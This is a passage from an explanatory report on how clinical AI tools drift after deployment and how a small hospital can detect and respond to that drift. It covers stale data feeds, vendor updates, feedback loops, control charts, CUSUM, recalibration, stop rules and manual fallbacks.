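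This model schedules clinics and does not triage emergencies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a sepsis alert. But it does show that a monthly average can hide a bad week or poor predictions for a small group of patients. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, and a far larger share of them were for women's health than at other times of day. A hospital that opens a new clinic could have the same problem with a tool that works well everywhere else.

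### When the same signs mean something different

Drift can also be a change in the relationship between a patient's signs and their illness. Suppose health centres near the example hospital start giving antibiotics before they refer patients. Some septic patients will arrive with less fever and a slower pulse, and the alert will underestimate their risk. The number of alerts might barely change, so staff would notice the problem only if they found more missed cases.

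Noori and colleagues saw something similar at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, where a model used pulse readings from a wearable sensor to predict whether tetanus was getting worse. Alerts became more frequent as patients deteriorated, but stayed frequent while they recovered. Treatments such as magnesium change the pulse wave, and the researchers suggest the training data may have included too few recovering patients. They followed only 15 patients, so this explanation is tentative.

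A new guideline can change the definition of an illness. In 2016, an international consensus redefined sepsis around organ failure instead of general signs of inflammation. Fosset and colleagues report that models trained on the old definition performed erratically when researchers tested them against the new one. If a tool's accuracy drops in the month a hospital changes its definition of sepsis, the hospital should apply both definitions to the same charts before it attributes the drop to the software.

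A language model can also lag behind updated guidelines. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots between April 2024 and March 2025 and found that only some reflected guidelines updated in 2023.

### Software that changes behind the same name

A vendor's update can improve a tool but make a hospital's existing threshold wrong. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* shows this for two tuberculosis screening products.

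| Product and version | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, version 6 | 62 | 61% |
| CAD4TB, version 7 | 50 | 73% |
| qXR, version 2 | 61 | 67% |
| qXR, version 3 | 60 | 74% |

Version 7 of CAD4TB is clearly better than version 6, but it needs a threshold as low as 50 to catch 90% of cases. A programme that installed it and kept the threshold at 62 would therefore catch fewer than 90%, and the share of people referred for a sputum test would probably fall on the day of the update. With qXR, the threshold for 90% sensitivity hardly moved after an update, but the threshold for 70% specificity fell from 67 to 51. Whether an update looks harmless therefore depends on how the programme chose its threshold.

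In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), a South African-led group, call for caution by users and regulation by authorities. Independent tests may not keep up with the updates. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) say that companies regularly release new versions, but that nobody had independently compared versions of this WHO-recommended product before.

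A hospital that installs version 7 of a tool knows which version it has, but the company that runs a language-model adviser can replace the model without changing the name that the hospital's software uses to call it. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that all nine providers it examined offered dated version names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. *MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, used general names to query models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in May 2026. None of the replies came with a fixed version identifier, so a hospital that saved every such reply still couldn't tell which version had written it.

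A chatbot's answers can change a lot over time. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* tested GPT-4o on four cancer cases in August 2024 and again in August 2025. The average score for its treatment recommendations rose from 0.50 to 0.88, although four cases are very few. In the thyroid study, the three chatbots changed their answers in seven, five and four of 12 scenarios within a year. Some new answers were closer to the guidelines and some were further away.

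An update can do harm even if it improves average accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that new versions can get questions wrong that the old version got right. For example, if a tool's score on 100 test cases rises from 80 to 85, the update may have corrected 12 wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong. Clinicians who had learned to trust the tool on those seven cases would have no warning.

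Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Noori and colleagues studied a language model that read charts for sepsis reporting at the University of California San Diego. They found that its repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time, but only 86.4% of the time when the question was whether the patient had an infection.

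A hospital that buys a tool like AI Consult can't assume the results of the Kenyan trial apply if the tool uses a different or later model.

### Data feeds that break or go stale

A tool receives its data through connections to the laboratory system and the patient record, and these can fail without an error message. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed a computer scientist who had worked in a medical institution's IT department. The interviewee recalled that the laboratory system there produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. This is one person's recollection, but shorter failures also occur in well-equipped hospitals. *P-WIN deployment* reports intermittent failures in requests for patient data during a 90-day silent trial in a children's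 intensive care unit.

A broken feed often leads to fewer alerts, which busy staff may welcome. The signs are missing values or the same value repeated for many patients.

A feed can also keep working while its data get old. The University Hospital of Bern, in Switzerland, uses a model called BEACON to warn intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. One of its inputs is lactate. Noori and colleagues recorded its predictions for 212 admissions over about three months. They grouped the predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed by the age of the last lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, even though those patients' circulation also failed within eight hours.

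The researchers think the model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Doctors test lactate often in patients who concern them, so an old result in the training data usually meant a stable patient. A nurse who sees the predicted risk fall may think the patient is improving, when nobody has tested the patient's blood for a day. Some of the difference in risk may be real, since patients with old results may have looked less ill at the time. But that can't justify a predicted risk of 1% for patients whose circulation was about to fail.

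BEACON's developers anticipated this problem and tested for it by altering their test data to simulate measurements at regular intervals. They found only a minor effect. But they had labelled any moment with a missing lactate or blood pressure measurement as "ambiguous" and left it out of both training and testing. Those were the moments when old results could mislead the model, so the test couldn't reveal the full effect.

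The finding may matter more where tests are rare, although this is an inference that the Bern study did not test. A day-old lactate result is unusual in a Swiss intensive care unit, but most results would be old in a hospital that tests once a day or runs out of reagents for a week. A model like BEACON could then rate nearly everyone as low risk and produce fewer alerts when staff had the least other information. An earlier silent trial would not have shown this effect if the supply problem began six months after go-live.

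### Why a useful alert can look wrong

A tool can also change the outcomes the hospital uses to evaluate it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If staff respond to a warning by giving fluids and drugs, and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the warning counts as a false alarm in a later evaluation because the predicted event never happened.

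At the example hospital, some flagged patients have an infection that has not yet damaged their organs, and prompt antibiotics may stop it from becoming sepsis. The table starts from the three-week silent trial, which had 290 alerts and 62 septic patients, and shows what a later chart review would find if treatment after an alert prevented some of those cases.

| | No cases prevented | 6 prevented | 20 prevented |
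|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 62 | 56 | 42 |
| Flagged | 50 | 44 | 30 |
| Missed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Measured sensitivity | 81% | 79% | 71% |
| Measured PPV | 17% | 15% | 10% |

The model is the same in every column. If the alert prevented six cases, the hospital would hardly notice the effect. If it prevented 20, PPV would fall below the hospital's criterion of one in eight, and managers might switch the alert off because its success had lowered its PPV.

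Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint based on simulations, show how to correct the figures. If the tool affects treatment only through its alerts, the missed cases stay the same, so

true sensitivity = 1 − (missed cases / cases expected without the tool) = 1 − 12/62 = 81%

The 62 comes from the silent trial, so the correction works only if nothing else has changed since then. If sepsis has become rarer and only 50 cases would now be expected, the true sensitivity is 1 − 12/50, or 76%. The researchers admit that the assumption of no other changes can't be tested and is often wrong. Their alternative is to estimate the effect of the treatment itself, but the example hospital doesn't have the statistical skills to do that.

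How much treatment distorts a tool's measured performance depends on the outcome used to check its predictions. If treatment prevents organ failure, a correct prediction can look wrong, but treatment doesn't change whether an earlier X-ray showed a fracture. Alerts can also make a sepsis tool look more accurate by prompting the tests and treatment that define sepsis, as may have happened in Houston.

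Alerts can also affect a tool's inputs. In Bern, staff tested lactate within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. Staff may have ordered the tests because they had noticed the same deterioration that triggered the alarms. But if the alarms did prompt the tests, flagged patients got fresh results while other patients' results grew older and those patients' scores fell.

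A tool can look accurate because acting on its predictions helps make them come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies patients an artificial lung if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a predicted chance of 9% is refused the treatment and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that a tool can stay accurate while causing harm, and that a fall in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit. A hospital that used a risk score to ration a few intensive care beds could cause harm that appears to confirm the score in the same way.

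### How retraining can make a tool worse

If staff have been acting on the tool's advice, recent records include the effects of that advice. This complicates the obvious response to drift, which is to retrain the model on those records.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same worrying combination of signs. Early treatment would reduce the number who develop sepsis from 40 to 10. The alert threshold is 30%. For simplicity, assume staff treat these patients early only if there is an alert.

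| Model in use | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | no | 40 |
| Original, trained on records from before go-live | 40% | yes | 10 |
| Retrained on records from the original's use | 10% | no | 40 |
| Retrained again | 40% | yes | 10 |

After the first retraining, the model classes these patients as safe and stops alerting staff to them, although they were safe only because staff treated them. This leads to 30 extra cases of sepsis for every 100 such patients. The next retraining restores the alert, and the one after that would remove it again. Real staff would treat some of these patients even without an alert, which would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

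In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that a score updated in this way may perform worse in practice even as the methods for fitting it improve. The problem has already come up in Scotland, where a national score predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, general practitioners could already see version 3 of the score when researchers built version 4, and may have acted on it to prevent some admissions.

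### How common serious drift is

Reliable figures on how often drift becomes serious are hard to find. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) states that clinical models frequently deteriorate significantly, but it is a narrative review with no new data. Most of the 21 experts Owens and colleagues interviewed could describe specific failures, nearly all of which were discovered by chance or through informal checks. Interviews like these show that failures happen and that hospitals overlook them, but they can't show how often.

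Studies that follow one model for years are more reassuring. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built a model from the 2016 and 2017 triage records of a medium-sized hospital in Perth, Australia. They tested it without retraining on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than at the start, and did not fall below 0.844 in any quarter. The worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

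Calibration held up less well. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The researchers also added up the predicted risks to forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day. These forecasts were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds, or about 12% of the roughly 62 daily admissions. In the original data, the error was almost zero. Retraining every three or six months reduced it to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds. This doesn't contradict the warning about retraining, because staff never saw the model's output and so couldn't act on it.

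*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Germany. The models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury showed no significant change in AUROC between years, up to 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. Neither hospital had the surge of alerts reported in American hospitals during the pandemic. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company. The team trained a separate model for each hospital on that hospital's own records, which a small hospital may not be able to do.

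Both studies took place in rich countries. Because they ran models on past records, they could detect gradual changes in patients and practice, but not a vendor's update, a data feed that fails at night or a nurse's response to an alert. The evidence suggests that a tool often keeps ranking patients accurately for years, but its predicted risks become inaccurate sooner, which can change how many patients an alert flags. It is not known how often sudden failures occur in under-resourced hospitals, but unreliable power, networks and laboratory supplies probably make some kinds more common there.

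## Detecting drift and responding to it

A hospital that installs a tool usually has to watch for these changes itself. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals often do too little monitoring of their own. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after deployment in 2024, and most of those that did had no continuous check for drift. A hospital with few staff can still catch many sudden failures with the simplest checks, which need no chart review.

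### Six checks, cheapest first

The hours below are invented for the example hospital and allow ten minutes per chart.

| Check | Who does it | How often | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool running? | triage nurse | every shift | 18 |
| Are inputs missing or odd? | clerk | weekly | 26 |
| Has the alert rate moved? | clerk | weekly | 9 |
| What share of alerts is true? | doctor | monthly, 40 charts | 80 |
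| Is the tool missing cases? | doctor | monthly, 20 charts | 40 |
| Do predicted and observed rates agree? | doctor and clerk | every three months | 12 |

For the first check, the nurse looks at the time of the latest score. She also opens a test record for a made-up patient whose readings never change. If that patient has always scored 62% and scores 48% today, somebody has changed the software, even if the vendor didn't announce it. This takes a minute, but the test record can't reveal a fault in the laboratory feed because its results don't pass through that feed. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), which covers health apps, not hospitals, recommends checking that outputs arrive on time and that the software used the right inputs.

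The second check covers those inputs. Each week the clerk records how many visits had a score within 30 minutes, how often each input was missing, how old the last lactate result was, and the median of each input. If the laboratory switched lactate to milligrams per decilitre, the lactate median would rise ninefold in a week. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* identifies new batches of reagent and new sampling procedures as other changes that can shift laboratory data. These weekly records won't reveal values that are wrong but plausible, such as a breathing rate that a busy nurse guessed.

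The alert rate shows whether the tool's output has changed, but a doctor has to read charts to determine whether the alerts are right. The 40 flagged charts must be a random sample, because the weekly readers examine overridden alerts, which are the most likely to be mistakes. The doctor needs to read about 155 charts to detect a fall in PPV from 17% to 10%, by the method used below for sensitivity, and this takes four months. Even then, PPV may have fallen because early treatment prevented sepsis.

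The doctor looks for missed cases by reading the charts of unflagged patients who died, went to intensive care or returned within three days. This search is smaller than the one in the silent trial, so it finds fewer cases. It can show that misses are becoming more common but can't measure sensitivity.

The last check compares predicted risks with outcomes. If the reviewed patients had an average predicted risk of 30% and only 17% had sepsis, the tool overestimates risk. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes a shortage of methods for making this comparison over time and proposes one. A small hospital has few septic patients in any risk group, so its data can probably support a comparison only every three months.

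### A control chart for the alert rate

A control chart is a graph of a regularly measured figure with two lines that mark how far it should vary by chance. The usual limits lie three standard deviations (a measure of spread, written as the Greek letter sigma) either side of the average. For a share p of n visits, they are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The example hospital has 840 visits a week and its alert normally flags 11.75% of them, so the limits are

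0.1175 ± 3 × √(0.1175 × 0.8825 / 840) = 0.1175 ± 0.033

or 8.4% and 15.1%. Any week with between 71 and 126 alerts falls inside them. If only chance were at work, a week would fall outside about once in seven years, so a week with 140 alerts deserves an explanation.

Epidemics, holidays and the weather make real alert rates vary more than this formula assumes. After about 25 weeks, the clerk should calculate the standard deviation of the hospital's weekly rates and redraw the limits if it is larger than the formula's 1.1 points. The clerk should leave out any week with a known fault, or the limits will be wide enough to hide the next fault.

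The clerk should plot the number of alerts as well as the rate. In the earlier example of a nearby hospital closing, visits rose to 150 a day and alerts to 19.2 a day. The rate was 12.8%, well inside its limits, but the nurses got 134 alerts a week instead of 99.

A control chart tests each week separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. If the alert rate rose by one standard deviation and stayed there, the chart would take 44 weeks on average to detect it.

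### CUSUM for small, lasting changes

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small differences from week to week. Dolin and colleagues give the formula for a rise as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ₀) − k)

Here x_t is this week's figure, μ₀ is the usual one, and S_{t−1} is last week's total. Each week the clerk subtracts the usual figure and a small allowance k from this week's figure, then adds the result to last week's total. If the new total is below zero, the clerk sets it to zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. When the total passes a warning line h, staff investigate and then restart the total from zero. A second chart with x_t and μ₀ swapped detects a fall.

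Suppose new thermometers at the example hospital read slightly too high from week 3. The clerk uses an allowance of 0.55 points (half a standard deviation) and a warning line of 5.55 (five standard deviations).

| Week | Alert rate | Difference from 11.75% | Less the allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | +0.25 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0% | −0.75 | −1.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.5% | +1.75 | +1.20 | 1.20 |
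| 4 | 13.0% | +1.25 | +0.70 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 14.0% | +2.25 | +1.70 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 12.5% | +0.75 | +0.20 | 3.80 |
| 7 | 13.8% | +2.05 | +1.50 | 5.30 |
| 8 | 13.4% | +1.65 | +1.10 | 6.40 |

The CUSUM total crosses the alarm threshold in week 8, although no single week's figure comes near the control chart's limit of 15.1%. With these settings, a CUSUM detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about ten weeks on average.

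A lower warning line detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing how clinical risk models treat different groups, tested several lines in 48 simulated runs that each contained a planted change. With the line at four standard deviations, the CUSUM detected 41 of the changes and gave a false alarm in 11 runs. With the line at eight, it detected 38 and gave a false alarm in three runs. The higher line seems the better choice in this simulation, though each simulated period had more data than the example hospital collects in a week.

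Staff can also use a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians override the tool. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar chart for how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that grades another system's work. A rise in overrides would be a reason to investigate, though it would not show whether the clinicians or the tool was right.

### A warning in Bern that came from small groups

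The intensive care unit in Bern that used BEACON, the organ-failure prediction model, also used a CUSUM to check whether the model worked equally well for men and women. Noori and colleagues compared the AUROC for the two sexes in consecutive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the gap reached 0.311 in early February 2026. The CUSUM rose to 0.231, just above its warning line of 0.225, and then fell.

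The researchers think the spike came from the small number of patients, not from a lasting change. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, or about 11 in each period. Suppose five of 11 women developed circulatory failure and each woman had one score. AUROC would then depend on 30 pairs, and an unusual score for one of the five could change six of them, moving the AUROC by 0.20. BEACON produced many scores per patient, but they came from the same few women.

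The warning line also had a weak basis. The researchers set it at four standard deviations and estimated the standard deviation from the first two periods. With only two values, the usual formula shows that the true standard deviation could be anything from about half the estimate to 30 times as large.

Over the whole three months, the AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. A CUSUM measures change from a starting point, so it would not detect a gap that existed at the start. The hospital also has to compare the groups' overall results, although with 64 women that comparison is uncertain too.

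### How long a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed

The number of septic patients limits how soon a hospital can detect a loss of sensitivity, however good its charts. If p₀ is the usual sensitivity and p₁ the lower one, the number of cases needed is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in a test that looks only for a fall, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall from 80% to 65% takes about 50 septic patients, or 17 days at the example hospital, which sees three a day. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 420 patients, or 20 weeks.

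These times are optimistic because they assume that staff find every septic patient, including those the tool missed. They also assume the 80% is exact, but the hospital estimated it from 62 patients. If we allow for chance in that estimate as well, detecting a fall to 65% takes roughly 215 new cases, or ten weeks. No number of new cases would reliably reveal a fall to 75%, because the silent trial was too small to distinguish 75% from 80%.

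Testing more often doesn't solve the problem, because it produces more false alarms. A hospital that ran a separate 5% test on each week's patients would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding charts has the same effect, and a hospital with 20 control charts would expect a false alarm about every four months. A hospital is better off with three or four charts that somebody has time to act on.

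The smallest hospitals can hardly monitor sensitivity. The hospital described earlier, with 20 visits a day, would take nine months to see 50 cases, so it has to rely on the first three checks, reviews of individual missed cases, and figures from elsewhere.

### Sharing the monitoring between hospitals

Hospitals that use the same product could share the work of monitoring it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated this at two large trusts in Britain's National Health Service. They ran 1,462 old chest X-rays through two commercial AI readers. The images stayed on each trust's own computers, and only summary figures went to a shared dashboard.

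The system doesn't need a reference outcome. It tracks how unusual the images look, how often the AI reports each finding, and how often human readers accept its output. It monitors the AI's reporting rate with a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart. A simple model first uses each patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the AI is to report the finding, so that a run of elderly patients doesn't set off an alarm. The chart then accumulates evidence that the odds of a report have doubled or halved.

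At the first trust, the system flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, most of which had a real problem such as poor positioning. The CUSUM charts gave signals for three findings from one product and one from the other. There were 40 charts, two for every finding, and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, so chance alone would produce about two signals. The researchers did not introduce a fault or check the output against diagnoses, so the study shows that the system can run but not that it can detect drift. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

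Only the third kind of monitoring has results from the second trust, because the platform deleted the raw data needed for the first two after 30 days, before anyone extracted them. Readers there accepted the AI's output about 70% of the time at first, and the fitted trend reaches a little over 80% by the tenth session, though no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The increase may reflect growing automation bias, as the paper's abstract suggests, but according to its results section, the study can't distinguish this from readers learning when to trust the AI.

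FAMOS did not combine patient outcomes across hospitals, which is where sharing could help most. Ten hospitals like the example hospital would together see 420 septic patients in two weeks instead of 20. But if sensitivity fell from 80% to 65% at only one of them, the combined figure would fall only to 78.5%. Pooling therefore suits faults that affect every hospital at once, such as a bad update, while each hospital still has to look for local faults, such as a broken laboratory feed.

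### Re-reading X-rays that the AI called normal

Missed cases are hardest to find when nobody else looks at the patient's results. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that would report normal X-rays with no human reader. UK law does not currently allow this because a human must sign off every report. If it did, hospitals would lose their usual way of finding errors, which is to notice when a radiologist disagrees with the first report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal, but they give no sample size or results. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend that tuberculosis programmes randomly sample people whom the software scored as negative, and adjust for the share they sampled.

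The sample has to be large. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software tuned for this purpose had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity of 28% to 67%. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, sensitivity is 99% and specificity is 50%. The software then labels 353 X-rays normal, including three that are abnormal. If sensitivity fell to 98%, it would miss six. A radiologist would have to re-read nearly 1,000 "normal" X-rays to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, which would take more than three months at ten a day. A hospital without a radiologist could send the sample to one elsewhere, since nobody needs the answer the same day.

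### What to do when a check fails

Dolin and colleagues distinguish between a change in the data and a fall in the tool's performance by more than an amount the hospital chose beforehand. The alert rate can be used to detect only the change in the data. For example, a new clinic for the elderly might raise the alert rate without making the tool any less accurate.

Staff should rule out a data fault first, because it is quick to check for and the other remedies can make its effects worse. Suppose the example hospital has 136 alerts in a week. The clerk finds that nearly all the extra alerts are for patients with a lactate result, and that the laboratory changed its units on Tuesday. The hospital needs to convert the units. Raising the alert threshold to bring the number back to 99 would have reduced the extra alerts, but it would also have made the tool less sensitive in patients without a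 lactate result, whose scores were correct.

If the data are sound, a doctor reviews about 20 recent alerts and any missed cases, which takes three or four hours. This sample is too small to measure accuracy, but it may show a pattern, such as many flagged patients with influenza. The hospital then has five main options.

The first option is to change the alert threshold, which suits a tool that still ranks patients well but flags too many or too few. This change may not be enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each device reduced false alarms, but the AI by itself still did worse than the usual two human readers and at least doubled the number of cases for discussion. The second option, recalibration, corrects the predicted risks.

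The third is to restrict the tool to the patients or times for which it works. Clinicians in Bern complained of frequent BEACON alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care. In the records, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and these were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alerts to doctors and kept the rest. Similarly, a hospital whose sepsis alert performs poorly in children could use it only for adults.

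The fourth option is to return to the previous version, which works only if the vendor has kept it and the hospital knows which one it was. The fifth is to switch the tool off. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also lists retraining and says the choice should depend on the level of risk. A small hospital would need the vendor to do the retraining. Retraining can remove useful alerts if the new records include patients whom the old alerts helped.

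Al-Horani and Tadesse propose numerical triggers for these decisions. A yellow warning leads to an investigation, orange to recalibration and red to a return to the previous version. The triggers include a 5% fall in AUROC and a population stability index above 0.1. This index compares the share of patients in each category before and after.

Neither trigger would work well at the example hospital. If its alert has an AUROC of 0.85, three weeks of patient data would give an estimate accurate only to within about 0.06, a margin larger than the 5% fall the trigger is meant to detect. The index, which is the sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the categories, can also be too slow to react. If the alert rate doubled from 11.75% to 23.5%, an index with two categories, flagged and unflagged, would be 0.098, just below the threshold for an investigation. The control chart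 would detect this change because its limit is 15.1%. Al-Horani and Tadesse do say that each institution must adjust the thresholds to its own patients.

### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a tool's predicted risks to match the rates the hospital observes. A common method works on the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the tool's predicted risk and p′ is the corrected risk. The term a shifts every prediction up or down, while b spreads predictions out if it is above 1 and draws them together if it is below 1. For example, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and a prediction of 10% becomes 25%.

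Suppose 17% of patients at the example hospital with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have sepsis. The odds for 30% are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and their logarithm (the logit) is −0.85. With a = −0.75 and b = 1, the corrected logit is −1.60, which corresponds to a risk of 17%.

The correction doesn't change the order in which the tool ranks patients, so AUROC stays the same. But it changes who gets an alert unless the hospital also moves the threshold. Patients who used to score 20% or above now score 11% or above. A hospital that left the threshold at 20% would flag only those whose original score was at least 35%, and might not realize why alerts had become rare.

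A university statistician could estimate a and b in an afternoon by fitting a logistic regression to data from local patients. The estimates would be uncertain because the number of charts is small. After six months, the monthly review would have covered 240 flagged patients, about 41 of them with sepsis. That is enough to estimate a to within about 0.34 if b is fixed at 1, so the corrected value for a prediction of 30% could be anywhere from 13% to 22%. Estimating b as well takes more patients, including some with low scores. The vendor must also agree to apply the correction.

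Recalibration can't repair a tool that has begun to rank patients wrongly. If outdated lactate results make very sick patients look safe, using a formula to raise or lower everyone's predicted risk still leaves those patients at the bottom of the list.

### Stop rules

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have an owner and "stop rules", which state in advance when the hospital will stop using a tool. Without these rules, a nurse who notices a problem with the alert at 2 a.m. has to decide alone whether she may ignore it. The example hospital's rules might look like this.

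| What staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| No new score for an hour, or an alert for every patient | Start the fallback procedure at once |
| The made-up patient's score has changed | Hide the tool's output until the vendor explains the change |
| The number or rate of alerts is outside its limits | Check the data within one working day |
| Fewer than one in eight of the last 155 reviewed alerts were true | Review the cases, then restrict the tool or switch it off unless prevented sepsis explains the fall |
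| A death or serious injury to which the advice may have contributed | Stop using the tool for similar patients until two doctors have reviewed the case |
| The vendor installs an untested update | Return to the old version or hide the output |

Any nurse on duty should be able to apply the first rule without permission. Restarting the tool is less urgent, so the hospital can require a test beforehand.

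Suspending a tool can also harm patients. By the earlier estimate, the sepsis alert gets about two patients a week treated faster, so a four-week suspension would mean slower treatment for about eight patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* makes a similar point about systems that block unsafe outputs or direct urgent cases. Switching one off may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should check beforehand that the fallback works.

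### The fallback procedure

The obvious fallback for an AI triage score is a manual scale such as the three-colour Interagency Integrated Triage Tool, which uses symptoms and fixed limits for vital signs. Unlike the South African Triage Scale, it doesn't require staff to calculate a score, which helps when the computers are down.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how hospitals in Papua New Guinea introduced the triage scale with a five-hour course and mentoring from visiting nurses, and later with smartphone lessons. Newly trained staff, including community health workers with little formal training, agreed closely with an experienced clinician (kappa above 0.8). At the assessment times recorded there, triaging the example hospital's 120 daily patients would take three to seven hours of nursing time a day, though the nurses already spend much of that time on triage. The scale does not guarantee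 safety, since it missed 22% to 30% of time-critical illness in four studies there. None of the studies tested it as a replacement for software that had failed.

A sepsis alert needs a different fallback, because ordinary triage continues without it but the hospital loses the repeated calculation of risk while patients wait. A nurse can partly replace this by remeasuring waiting patients' vital signs at fixed times and making a concern call for anyone who has worsened.

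The printed forms, a thermometer, a watch and the on-call numbers should be in a box at the triage desk. Staff also need practice, particularly those who joined after go-live and have never worked without the tool. The example hospital could hold a one-hour drill twice a year for each of its 12 nurses, which takes 24 nurse-hours a year. During the drill, the tool keeps running on a screen that only a senior nurse can see, and she steps in if the others overlook a patient in danger. Afterwards she can compare their decisions with the tool's, and note how long they took to switch to paper and how many forms they left incomplete. There seems to be little evidence on how often such drills are needed.

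The hospital should write an incident report whenever staff use the fallback outside a drill, and after any harm or near miss to which the tool's advice may have contributed. It should send the report to the vendor, ask whether other customers have had the same problem, and inform the medical device regulator where there is one. Nash and colleagues warn that such reports are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

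### Testing again before a restart or after an update

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing a tool whenever someone retrains the model, moves a threshold or changes how inputs reach it. A small hospital can't repeat its whole silent trial each time, so the extent of retesting should depend on the change.

| What changed | Test before staff see the output again |
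|---|---|
| Somebody repaired a data feed | Made-up patient, inputs and number of alerts for three days |
| The hospital moved the threshold | Number of alerts at the new threshold, from stored scores |
| The hospital recalibrated the tool | Predicted and observed rates in patients not used for the recalibration |
| The vendor supplied a new version | Old and new versions side by side for two weeks |
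| The vendor supplied a different model | A new silent trial |

Chen and colleagues describe what can happen without such a test. When researchers compared two versions of Lunit's tuberculosis software, the median score rose from 0.35 with the old version to 0.61 with the new one. If a programme had kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%, leading to about 227 more unnecessary sputum tests for every 1,000 people without tuberculosis. A new threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but specificity was then not significantly better than with the old version. Chen and colleagues recommend that programmes lock the version they use, test each update with its output hidden and keep a plan for returning to the previous version.

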